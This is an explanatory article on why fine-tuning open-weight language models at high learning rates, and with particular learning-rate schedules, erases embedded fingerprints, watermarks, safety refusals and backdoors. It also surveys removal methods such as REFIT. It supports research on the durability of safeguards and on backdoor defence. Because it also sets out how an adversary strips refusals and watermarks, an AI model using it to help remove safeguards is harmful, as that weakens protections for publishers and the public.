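# Fine-tuning at a high learning rate as a way to strip embedded behaviours from open-weight language models

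## Open weights, embedded behaviours and fine-tuning

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight language model, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are two well-known families of such models. Before release, the publisher can build behaviours into the weights, such as a statistical mark in the text the model generates, a secret answer that shows where the model came from, a habit of refusing dangerous requests, or a backdoor. Anyone who downloads the model can then fine-tune it, or train it further, which can weaken or erase an embedded behaviour even when the new training data have nothing to do with it. The extent of the erasure depends heavily on the learning rate, the number that scales each change to the weights. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can therefore remove a publisher's safeguards, as well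 as behaviours added by someone who tampered with the model.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) played both the publisher and the stranger. As the publisher, they trained 1,024 secret pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Each pair joins the opening of an English sentence to a particular next word that an unaltered model would seldom choose. A publisher who suspects a company of running its model without permission can send in the openings and count how often the expected word comes back. Then, as the stranger, the researchers fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. Only 8.9% of the pairs survived when the secret words had been picked at random from the vocabulary, compared with 77% when they were words that the original model rated as unlikely but sensible.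 In one example of the sensible design, the opening "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" has a continuation that starts "as enzymes", while the random design joins a nearly identical opening to a remark about Le Corbusier's architecture.

With the same model and the same fine-tuning, the signal was almost gone in one case and mostly intact in the other. The learning rate was low, at 1e-5.

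### Four kinds of behaviour, and who wants them kept

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding model might normally write secure programs but insert a security hole when the prompt contains an unusual string of characters. Only the person who planted the backdoor wants it to survive fine-tuning.

The secret pairs in the Llama experiment are a fingerprint, which is a query and response, or a similar signal, that a publisher uses to show that a model derives from its own. A fingerprint works as a backdoor used for a legitimate purpose, with the secret query as the trigger, and Nasery and colleagues trace the technique to research on backdoors. The publisher wants the fingerprint to last, while a company that hosts the model in breach of its licence would want to remove it.

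A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that the holder of a key can detect. In one common design, the key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, with a new division after each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose favoured ones. Readers don't notice, but over a couple of hundred words the key holder can count more favoured words than chance would explain. Companies that serve a model over the internet can add this bias as each word is chosen. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fails with open weights, because the user controls how words are chosen and can leave the step out. The bias therefore has to be in the weights. Publishers want it to stay there, as do teachers, platforms and regulators who need to tell machine text from human text.

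Refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent, are the most familiar of the four. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, note that moderation, monitoring and access controls stop working once the weights are public, which leaves safeguards in the weights as one of the few options. The publisher and the public have an interest in refusals surviving, as does a business that builds a product on the model and doesn't want to ship an unsafe one by accident.

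Durability, in what follows, means how well any of these behaviours survives changes to the weights.

### What happens when someone fine-tunes a model

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In training, a program shows the model some text and computes the loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The program then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

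Each such adjustment to the weights is called a step. The program bases each step on a batch of examples, and one pass through the whole data set is an epoch. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too low, the model hardly learns. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and damages things the model already knew. Most runs vary the rate according to a schedule, which typically raises it from zero during a short warm-up and then gradually lowers it.

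Instruction fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into something like an assistant by training it further on pairs of instructions and answers. Alpaca's training script computes the loss only on the answers, so the model is trained to produce answers, not instructions.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the popular alternative that uses less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the formula for the adapted weights as W′ = W + γBA, where W is one of the model's original tables of weights, which stays fixed, B and A are two much thinner tables that LoRA trains, and γ is a constant. In its smallest version, LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B trains about three million numbers instead of eight billion. The user can save the result as a small separate file and load it alongside the original model.

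### The Alpaca data and recipe

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built the *Alpaca* data set at Stanford for less than $500. They started from 175 instructions written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate about 52,000 more, each with an answer. About 40% of the entries also include an input that the instruction applies to. One instruction is to translate "I love you" into French, and another is to name two types of desert biome. Levanter's *Custom Fine-Tuning*, a tutorial for a Stanford training program, warns that some examples make little sense and some are wrong.

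The recipe on the Stanford Alpaca code page is full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model with a batch of 128 examples, a learning rate of 2e-5 (0.00002) and three epochs. The learning rate warms up over the first 3% of the steps and then declines along a cosine curve. In Levanter, this becomes 1,218 steps, just short of three full passes, with a warm-up of about 37 steps. The original run took three hours on eight data-centre graphics cards and cost under $100.

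That price matters because the same fine-tuning run can be used to attack any behaviour a publisher has embedded. The Alpaca team faced a small version of this problem. They watermarked the output of their public demo, but conceded in the same announcement that people could get round the watermark once the weights were released.

Alpaca is an old data set, but researchers still use it as a stand-in for the fine-tuning an ordinary user might do, which makes experiments from different years easier to compare.

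### Usual and high learning rates

Later work kept Stanford's learning rate of 2e-5. *LLM2LLM* (2024) used the recipe almost unchanged, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used the same rate, held constant, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which tested several rates on Alpaca, 5e-5 did slightly better than 2e-5, scoring about 48% against 44% on a test of instruction-following. Full fine-tuning of models in this size range usually uses a rate between 1e-5 and 5e-5. A high rate is several times the usual one, often about ten times, so it starts at around 1e-4 or 2e-4.

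LoRA needs higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. A widely known early version of Alpaca, tloen's *alpaca-lora-7b*, used 3e-4, fifteen times Stanford's rate. Thinking Machines tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under about a hundred steps. They say they have no adequate theory of why. Given these results, a few times 1e-4 is ordinary for LoRA, and a high rate begins at 1e-3 or a little above.

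A learning rate of 2e-4 is aggressive for full fine-tuning but unremarkable for LoRA, so a report that a behaviour "survived fine-tuning at 2e-4" is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

### What counts as removal

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires. They measure a fingerprint by its fingerprint success rate, the share of secret queries that still get the expected response. For refusals, they usually count how many harmful requests the model answers.

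Measuring watermark removal takes a little more care, because a detector can also flag unwatermarked text. Researchers first set a false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts they will allow the detector to flag, at say 1% or 5%. They then report the true positive rate, the share of watermarked texts the detector catches at that setting. After Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a small watermarked model on web text for 500 steps, the detector caught 87% of its output at a 5% false positive rate and 74% at 1%. If fine-tuning removed the watermark completely, those detection rates would fall to 5% and 1%, not zero.

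Even a sound measure can mislead if researchers apply it to only one kind of text. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a watermarked Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Detection stayed high when the model continued news articles but dropped when it answered instructions, the kind of text it had just been trained on. Fingerprint papers also differ in what they count. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all of its fingerprinted models with three or seven billion weights kept their fingerprints through three epochs at a learning rate of 2e-5, some on Alpaca and others on medical conversations. This result is a share of models that still pass a test, whereas the 8.9% and 77% above are shares of individual pairs.

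Removal succeeds only if the behaviour is gone and the model is still useful. Overwriting every weight with a random number would eliminate any backdoor, watermark, fingerprint or refusal, but it would also destroy the model. A removal rate therefore means very little without a figure for the ability lost, or capability loss. This loss is a particular concern at high learning rates. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin et al.) recommends small rates because they better preserve general ability when a model learns a specialism.

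Some researchers measure usefulness with sets of test questions. The OpenLLM score, for example, averages results from six tests, which include general knowledge, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Others use perplexity, which measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, with lower values indicating more fluent writing. In tests on Llama-2-7B by Gloaguen and colleagues, 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text cut detection of one watermark from 99% to 35%, at a 5% false positive rate, while perplexity improved from 6.6 to 5.7. But perplexity is a weak check of usefulness, because a model can still write fluently after losing its ability to do arithmetic.

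Embedding a behaviour also reduces the model's capability. Nasery and colleagues normally kept the fingerprinted model close to the original while training it on the fingerprint pairs. When they removed that constraint, survival of the random-word pairs rose from 8.9% to 39.8%, but the model's OpenLLM score fell from 55.8 to 43.5 before anyone else had modified it.

### Three people who might fine-tune

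The most common fine-tuner is an ordinary user who wants a customer-service bot or a better maths tutor, trains at a typical learning rate, and removes an embedded behaviour without meaning to or noticing. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face as evidence that people routinely edit and repost models. A watermark that doesn't survive ordinary fine-tuning has failed for most practical purposes, even if nobody tried to remove it.

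Some users fine-tune a downloaded model to remove any embedded behaviours because they do not fully trust its source. For them, a high learning rate may be sensible, and some loss of ability may be acceptable.

The adversary wants to remove a safeguard, whether refusals, a watermark or a fingerprint. Qi and colleagues treat accidental removal as a question about the average case and deliberate removal as a question about the worst case, and a safeguard can pass the first test but fail the second. Even so, the fine-tuning procedure may be identical in both cases. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the simulated adversary continues with the ordinary user's recipe on public web text, at the same learning rate of 2e-4. After 1,000 steps, detection of an older watermark at a 1% false positive rate fell to between 17% and 19% on the two models tested, compared with 60% and 66% for the paper's own design.

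None of these people needs to know the trigger or the key to start, because general-purpose data and a high learning rate are enough. Without the trigger or key, though, they cannot easily tell whether the behaviour is gone. Refusals are the exception, since anyone can type in a harmful request and see how the model responds. A careful user worried about a backdoor has no trigger to try, and an adversary trying to remove a fingerprint does not know which queries to send. Experimenters know the trigger or key, so they can stop training as soon as their measure of the behaviour drops. People who don't know it have reason to train harder, and to accept more damage to the model, to be more confident that the behaviour is gone.

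## How a large learning rate overwrites a behaviour the data never mentions

Training on thousands of unrelated Alpaca examples, such as one about desert biomes, can erase a model's learned responses to backdoor triggers and secret fingerprint queries. These embedded behaviours depend on the same weights as ordinary answers. Every training step changes nearly all of those weights, by an amount that scales with the learning rate, and because the examples never trigger the embedded behaviours, training on them does nothing to repair the damage.

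### One training step

For each answer token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient has one number g for each weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts ηg from each weight, where η is the learning rate.

Developers nearly always train language models with a more elaborate rule that comes from Kingma and Ba's *Adam* (2014), or with a close variant. For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of its square, v. With the default settings, one step is:

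m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, the top and bottom of the fraction would both shrink a hundredfold, and the weight would move just as far. How far a weight moves depends mainly on how consistent its gradient is. A weight whose gradient stays the same moves by η at each step, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign has an m near zero and moves much less. Adam therefore moves even weights that barely affect the clean loss, which plain gradient descent would leave almost where they were.

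Kingma and Ba also give a limit on how far a weight can move in one step. The limit is η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) when 1 − β₁ is greater than √(1 − β₂), and η otherwise. The default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, fall under the first case and give a limit of about 3.2η.

That limit is too low. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), Miahi and Belilovsky constructed a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, and the step peaked at 6.57η. They put the worst case at 10η, and *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) derives a bound with the same factor, √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)). Real training rarely produces such a sequence, and Miahi and Belilovsky expect typical steps to stay close to η, although they didn't measure the ratio directly.

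### Why unrelated data can do damage

Suppose a publisher has trained a model to give a secret response to a secret query. One small step of gradient descent on clean data changes the log-probability of that response by approximately

−η × (gradient of the secret response's log-probability · gradient of the clean loss),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The answer is zero only if the two gradients have no weights in common or the products happen to cancel. Overlap is almost certain. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, although their runs used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, not instruction fine-tuning.

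The change can go either way, so a single step on clean data might strengthen the fingerprint. But the publisher has usually trained the secret response to a probability near one, so it can fall much further than it can rise. During the publisher's own training, any drop in that probability raised the loss on the secret pair, and later steps corrected it. When someone else fine-tunes the model on Alpaca, the secret pair never appears in a batch, so training no longer corrects these drops.

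Clean data may also weaken the behaviour directly. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a model that becomes more likely to continue a sentence sensibly has less probability left for a bizarre continuation. This may partly explain why the random-word fingerprints in the Llama experiment survived much less often than the plausible ones.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, turned this kind of calculation into a limit on forgetting. They proved that a single step of gradient descent raises the loss on old tasks by at most

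C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where L is the loss on the current batch and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. For small steps the first term dominates, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the most the model can forget in that step. The formula gives a ceiling, not a forecast, and the proof doesn't cover Adam, whose steps don't shrink when the gradient does.

### How far the weights move on Alpaca

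Three epochs on Alpaca's 52,002 examples, at 128 per batch, take about 1,220 steps. Under Stanford's cosine schedule, the learning rate averages about half its peak, so a weight that moves by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step ends up

1,220 × 0.00002 × ½ ≈ 0.012

from where it started. A weight pushed up or down at random travels much less, because most of the pushes cancel. Its typical distance is η√(3N/8), where N is the number of steps and 3/8 is the average of the squared cosine schedule, and this comes to about 0.0004. Adam's running average doesn't alter the total much, since it mostly spreads the effect of each gradient over the next ten steps or so. Both distances scale with the learning rate.

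| Peak learning rate | Always pushed one way | Pushed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 (Stanford's) | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| 2e-4 (ten times higher) | 0.12 | 0.004 |

Miahi and Belilovsky, working with models of up to seven billion weights, put the size of a typical weight at about 0.01. Random pushes at Stanford's rate therefore change a typical weight by about 4% of its size, which most behaviours could plausibly survive, while ten times that rate changes it by about 40%. Even at the lower rate, consistent pushes in one direction could replace a weight's value entirely, but few weights receive them because the gradient weakens or reverses once the model has learned the pattern that produced it.

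Measurements on released models fall between the two estimates. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, compared several fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that individual weights had usually moved by less than 0.002. Those models were trained on different data with different recipes, so the measurements can confirm only the order of magnitude of the estimates. Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a model on a very large amount of extra text, moved weights by around 0.03.

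In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the change in a model's weights as a fraction of their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares). Instruction fine-tuning moved Olmo-3, a fully documented open model with seven billion weights, by 15–16%, and late stretches of its pretraining moved it by 37–38%. By the rough estimate above, 1,220 steps of random pushes alone at a learning rate of 2e-4 would move a model about as far as one of those stretches of pretraining.

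But how much a model's behaviour changes depends on more than how far its weights move. Shiromani also compared each update with a random change of the same size. Instruction fine-tuning had altered the output probabilities on ordinary text about five times as much as a random change would have. In smaller training runs this ratio fell as the weights moved further, so a growing part of the movement had little effect on those probabilities. Such movement could still disturb a behaviour that ordinary text never brings out, but Shiromani didn't test for that.

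### Small updates can disappear in rounding

The arithmetic above assumes that the computer records every small change. Many fine-tuners store weights in bf16, a number format with only about two or three significant decimal digits, so rounding can erase small changes. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, states that rounding discards any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights discards updates up to 1/256.

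*What Should We Freeze?* (2026) converts this into approximate cut-offs for each learning rate. At 2e-5, weights larger than about 0.008 stay frozen, which includes the typical weight of 0.01. The cut-off rises to about 0.03 at 1e-4 and, by the same formula, to about 0.06 at 2e-4. In this setting, a higher rate moves weights further and also moves many that would otherwise stay frozen. Shiromani saw this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the share of frozen weights fell from 99% at 5e-7 to about 90% at 5e-6 and to between 36% and 46% at 5e-5.

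The usual remedy is to keep a second, more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes build up until they are large enough not to be rounded away. Without that copy, an embedded behaviour might survive ordinary fine-tuning only because rounding erased the small updates, and then disappear at a higher learning rate. No experiment described here tests this possibility on a backdoor or fingerprint, but it makes two runs at the same learning rate hard to compare if only one kept the precise copy.

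### A simple model of removal speed

Near its lowest point, the clean loss behaves roughly like a bowl. Picture the weights sitting some distance d from the bottom along one direction, because the publisher's training moved them there. If the bowl has curvature λ in that direction, the loss is ½λd² and the gradient is λd. A step of gradient descent therefore gives

d ← d − ηλd = (1 − ηλ)d.

Each step shrinks the distance by the same fraction, and halving the distance takes about 0.69/(ηλ) steps as long as ηλ is small. Raising the learning rate η tenfold therefore cuts the number of steps to a tenth, and if the behaviour depends on that distance, it should disappear ten times as fast.

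Because the learning rate follows a schedule, the share of the distance that remains after a whole run is about e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For the Alpaca run, S is 0.012 at Stanford's rate and 0.12 at ten times that rate, the same totals as in the calculation for a weight always pushed one way. The curvatures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Curvature λ | Distance left at 2e-5 | Distance left at 2e-4 |
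|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 94% | 54% |
| 50 | 54% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | almost none | training diverges |

At the usual learning rate, 1,220 steps have little effect along the direction with a curvature of 5. At ten times the rate, the same number of steps has the effect that the usual rate has along a direction with ten times the curvature. A high learning rate can therefore change parts of a behaviour that a normal run is too short to affect. But a direction that is completely flat for the clean data has no gradient, so in this model the behaviour remains unchanged along it at any learning rate.

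The last row shows where the speed-up ends. Once ηλ passes 2, the factor 1 − ηλ drops below −1, and each step crosses the minimum and ends farther from it than it began. At a curvature of 20,000 and a rate of 2e-4, the factor is −3, so the error changes sign and triples with each step. Training is stable only if η stays below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature in any direction. The steepest direction therefore limits the rate for all the others, including the gentle ones where an embedded behaviour might lie.

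Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use the same relationship and take 1/L as the standard rate, where L is at least as large as the steepest curvature. Some defences, including their own, raise the curvature to force an attacker to take smaller steps. Their tests show that the proportional rule is only approximate. When they retrained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to recover biology knowledge that earlier training had removed, raising the rate tenfold, from 1e-6 to 1e-5, cut the number of steps only from 120 to 23.

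### Where the simple model fails

In real networks, curvature changes during training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe a well-known pattern in smaller neural networks trained by plain gradient descent. The steepest curvature, called sharpness, tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, at what is called the edge of stability. An excessive learning rate can also push a network out of a steep region into a flatter one where it settles, so crossing the limit doesn't always ruin a run. Rofin and colleagues caution that there is no definitive proof that large language models follow the same pattern, since developers train them with adaptive optimisers on noisy batches, usually in a single pass through the data.

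Training is also noisy. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights never settle at the bottom. In a noisy version of the bowl that Shiromani uses to describe pretraining, the weights eventually spread equally far in every direction that has any curvature. The variance of this spread is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, so ten times the rate spreads the weights about 3.2 times as wide. Directions with little curvature take longer to reach their full spread, but a higher rate shortens that time. Shiromani lists several ways in which the model departs from the data, including that it holds the curvature and the learning rate fixed and predicts that weights drift apart faster than they do.

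Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam can move the weights along flat directions, where the clean loss doesn't change. Suppose the clean loss depends on two weights, a and b, only through the sum 3a + b, while a backdoor depends on a − 3b. Gradient descent changes a three times as much as b, so a − 3b stays the same and the backdoor survives. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so with steady gradients it moves both weights by the same amount, the learning rate η. If both go down, a − 3b rises by 2η at every step. This rise doesn't affect the clean loss, and its speed is proportional to the learning rate.

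Adding noise to the bowl leads to the same conclusion. Shiromani notes that an optimiser such as Adam lets weights with low curvature drift further than weights with high curvature. A publisher therefore can't count on a behaviour lasting just because it sits where the clean loss is flat.

The bowl also has a single lowest point in every direction that isn't flat. A language model, however, has far more weights than it needs to fit a dataset like Alpaca, and many different settings of those weights fit the data about equally well. These settings may differ in whether they retain the backdoor, and we can't predict which one a run will reach just from how quickly it lowers the loss.

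### Does a higher rate lead to a different model?

*GeRe* (2025), which studies language models trained on a succession of tasks, describes it as well established that higher learning rates teach the new task more thoroughly but cause more forgetting of earlier knowledge. Prashant and colleagues measured this trade-off by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors. At a standard learning rate, accuracy on those facts rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, while the average score on four general tests fell by 9.6 points. At a small rate, accuracy reached only 65.8% and the general average fell by 1.5 points, so the model may have forgotten less simply because it learned less.

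Rofin and colleagues removed that ambiguity by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After a short warm-up they held the learning rate constant, so different schedules couldn't explain the results, and they tracked scores on six tests of general ability. When two runs fitted the conversations equally well, the one with the higher learning rate scored worse on the tests.

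Rofin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed each model internally, using the angle between its main patterns of activity before and after. At any given training loss, a higher rate produced a larger angle, and most of the difference appeared early in the run. All the runs started from the same models with the same number of weights, but the amount of forgetting depended on the rate. This is evidence against the idea that a model forgets only because it has limited room for new material.

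In their explanation, the internal change grows in proportion to the length of a step, but the drop in loss levels off as the step approaches the bottom of the bowl. In the simple model above, a step to the bottom lowers the loss only 5.3 times as much as a step a tenth as long. Reaching the same loss with large steps therefore takes more total movement, which changes more of the original model.

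The same effect appeared in a toy network with 100 features, in which the strength of each feature was the product of two trainable numbers. The starting network had some features that the new data required and some that it didn't. There were fewer training examples than features, so many combinations of features could fit the data perfectly. Small and large steps both brought the loss close to zero, but the large steps erased many of the old features that the new task didn't need, while the small steps kept more of them. An embedded behaviour resembles those old features, because a model can fit the clean data with or without it.

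The resemblance suggests that the same mechanism removes backdoors, watermarks or fingerprints, but this is still a hypothesis. Rofin and colleagues tested general abilities, which depend on knowledge spread through the model and probably get some support from ordinary instruction data. A backdoor gets no such support, so it might be easier to lose. But its publisher may have trained it much harder than any single fact, which might make it more durable. Also, two runs with equal training loss may not have moved the weights equally far, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates could come from the weights moving farther rather than from anything special about large steps.

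The same experiments suggest that what counts as a high rate depends on how the publisher trained the model. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that models became sharper as this happened. They estimated sharpness by measuring how much small random changes to the weights shifted the model's predictions. In SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, both sharpness and the amount forgotten in later fine-tuning jumped during the final reduction of the rate. The evidence is mostly correlational, and they do not claim that the lower pretraining rate caused the extra forgetting. If it did, the same fine-tuning recipe could erase much more from one model than from another of the same size whose publisher had finished pretraining at a higher rate.

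## How the learning-rate schedule changes what survives

The peak learning rate sets only the size of the largest steps. Two runs with the same peak can move the weights very different distances and differ in how settled the weights are at the end, depending on how long the rate stays high and how low it finishes.

### Four common schedules

In the formulas below, η is the peak rate, η_t is the rate at step t, and T is the total number of steps. The simplest schedule is constant, with η_t = η throughout.

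Stanford's Alpaca recipe uses warm-up with cosine decay. The rate climbs in a straight line over the first W steps and then falls along half a cosine wave:

η_t = η · t/W, while t < W

η_t = ½η · [1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))], from then on

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, introduced the slanted triangular schedule for adapting a language model to tasks such as sorting film reviews into good and bad. A quantity p climbs from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the run and then falls back to 0, in a straight line each way. With their usual settings the rate is

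η_t = η · (1 + 31p)/32,

so it starts and ends at 1/32 of its peak.

A cyclical schedule, the subject of *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (2015), goes up and down repeatedly between a minimum and a maximum. If each rise or fall takes s steps, and c = ⌊1 + t/(2s)⌋ is the number of the current cycle, then

η_t = η_min + (η_max − η_min) · (1 − |t/s − 2c + 1|).

The next table applies the earlier estimates of movement to an Alpaca run of 1,220 steps with a peak learning rate of 2e-4. In the cyclical run, the rate varies between 2e-5 and 2e-4. The last column again uses an invented curvature of 5.

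| Schedule | Always pushed one way | Pushed at random | Distance left in the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.244 | 0.0070 | 30% |
| Warm-up and cosine decay | 0.122 | 0.0043 | 54% |
| Slanted triangular | 0.126 | 0.0041 | 53% |
| Cyclical | 0.134 | 0.0042 | 51% |

The constant schedule's total learning rate, summed over all steps, is twice the cosine schedule's. The other three totals are nearly equal, so if those schedules remove different amounts of a behaviour, the cause is probably the timing of the large steps.

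The planned length of a run also matters, because the schedule spreads the decay over the whole run. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of training methods that protect language models from picking up bad traits, used linear decay from a peak of 1e-5 in runs of one and three epochs. By the end of the first epoch, the rate had fallen to zero in the one-epoch run but only to 6.85e-6 in the three-epoch run. The rates over that epoch add up to about 0.0007 in the one-epoch run and 0.0012 in the three-epoch run. A model saved a third of the way through the longer run has therefore had about 1.6 times as much total learning rate as the finished model from the shorter one.

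### Why the high phase comes first

In the noise-free bowl described earlier, the order of high and low rates makes no difference, because each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − η_tλ and the product of these factors is the same in any order.

The argument for starting with a high learning rate depends on noise in training. At a high rate, this noise spreads the weights more widely, which hurts ordinary performance. Lowering the rate narrows the spread, and performance on the clean data recovers. The clean data never exercise the embedded behaviour, so lowering the rate does not help restore it. If the high-rate phase came last, the run would end with the weights at their most widely spread, before ordinary performance could recover.

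A second argument is that the loss of a real network has many low points. Large steps can carry the weights out of the region where the publisher left them, and a low rate then lets them settle somewhere else. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) is consistent with this. In image classifiers, retraining the model on its original data could bring back a watermark that had faded during fine-tuning, provided the weights had not moved too far from their old region.

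Networks can recover from large disruptions during training. *Exploring loss function topology with cyclical learning rates* (2017) describes a run in which the training loss jumped about ten-thousandfold as the learning rate passed 0.255, but training recovered at even higher rates. In another run, a single learning-rate cycle between 0.1 and 1.0 brought test accuracy to 93% in 20,000 steps. The paper named this fast training at very high rates "super-convergence".

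Howard and Ruder proposed the slanted triangular learning-rate schedule as one of several ways to help a model keep its earlier knowledge while it learned a new task. A schedule with this shape can preserve or erase what the model learned earlier, depending on the peak learning rate.

### Watermarks that seemed to survive fine-tuning

Researchers first used high-then-low schedules to remove watermarks from image classifiers. A classifier's watermark is usually a set of secret pictures with labels chosen by the owner, so it resembles a language-model fingerprint more than a text watermark. Several early papers reported that such watermarks survived fine-tuning, even on all the clean original training data.

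Chen, Ding and colleagues argued in *REFIT* (2019) that those tests had used learning rates that were too low. One had fine-tuned at 0.001, a hundredth of the original training's starting rate. Chen and colleagues embedded the same watermark, started fine-tuning at 1e-5 and doubled the rate every 20 epochs. Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the watermark at around 0.001 and a noticeable effect at about 0.005, but removing it required a still higher rate. After each doubling, accuracy on ordinary pictures dipped and then recovered, while accuracy on the watermark pictures kept falling.

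Someone who doesn't know the secret pictures can choose the starting rate by watching ordinary accuracy. The rate should be high enough to reduce accuracy in the first few steps, but low enough for accuracy to recover by the end. REFIT's usual schedule starts at about 0.05 and multiplies the rate by 0.9 every 500 steps.

Chen and colleagues tested REFIT mainly on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They tried four kinds of watermark, all of which the models recognised perfectly at the start. Older fine-tuning recipes left recognition above 95%, whereas REFIT always brought it below the level an owner would need to claim the model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, that level was 20% for most of the watermarks.

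The effect on accuracy depended on how much data the attacker had. With 80% of the original training pictures, the cleaned models were slightly more accurate than the watermarked ones. With 20%, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.8% to 68.9% for one type of watermark. Penalising changes to weights that matter to ordinary accuracy raised this to 71.8%, and adding extra pictures labelled by the watermarked model raised it to 72.0%.

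Part of the loss with little data may come from the schedule. REFIT lowers the learning rate after a set number of steps, and a smaller data set has fewer steps per epoch. With batches of 100 pictures, 20 epochs on 80% of CIFAR-100 lower the rate from 0.05 to about 0.009, but 20 epochs on 20% of it lower the rate only to 0.033, so the second run spends barely any time at a low rate.

*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020), which proposes a rival method, criticises REFIT for depending heavily on the learning rate. In its tests, a poorly chosen rate either left the watermark in place or reduced accuracy. In the REFIT paper, Chen and colleagues found that a starting rate of 0.05 worked fairly well across data sets and watermarks, but the best rate for each ranged from 0.003 to 0.15.

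### Removing a backdoor in one update

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, asked how long a backdoor lasts in a classifier whose owner keeps updating it with new data. Their theory treats the clean loss and the backdoor loss as two bowls, each with a single lowest point. According to Theorem 4.3, fine-tuning on clean data brings the weights within a distance ε of the clean optimum in

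αγ_p / [ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)]

steps. Here α is the share of the original training data that the attacker poisoned, σ_b and σ_p are the smallest curvatures of the clean and backdoor losses, and γ_p is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss. In plain words, enough clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor, and heavier poisoning takes longer to undo.

The theorem assumes a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t), which starts high and falls quickly. By the hundredth step, it is a hundredth of its initial value. According to Corollary 4.4, this schedule approaches the clean optimum fastest.

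The theory gives only loose support for removing backdoors this way in real networks. Its proof takes a recurrence that holds for the squared distance and applies it to the distance itself, so the number of steps may grow with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. The larger problem is that the theory assumes the model has no backdoor at the bowl's single lowest point, which is not guaranteed in real networks.

The experiments are more persuasive. Li and colleagues put three kinds of backdoor into ResNet-9, a small image network. They updated it repeatedly on slightly rotated or recoloured pictures, for five epochs at a time, and counted how many of 14 later updates passed before the attack success rate fell below 50%. Raising a constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut this count to zero for every attack. But after 15 updates at the high rate, accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on handwritten digits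 and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

A slanted triangular schedule that rose from zero to 0.5 and fell back to zero avoided most of that damage. In most cases a single update removed the backdoor, while accuracy stayed at 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. The schedule had the same peak as the constant run but half the total learning rate, so finishing at a low rate appears to have preserved the model's accuracy without preserving the backdoor.

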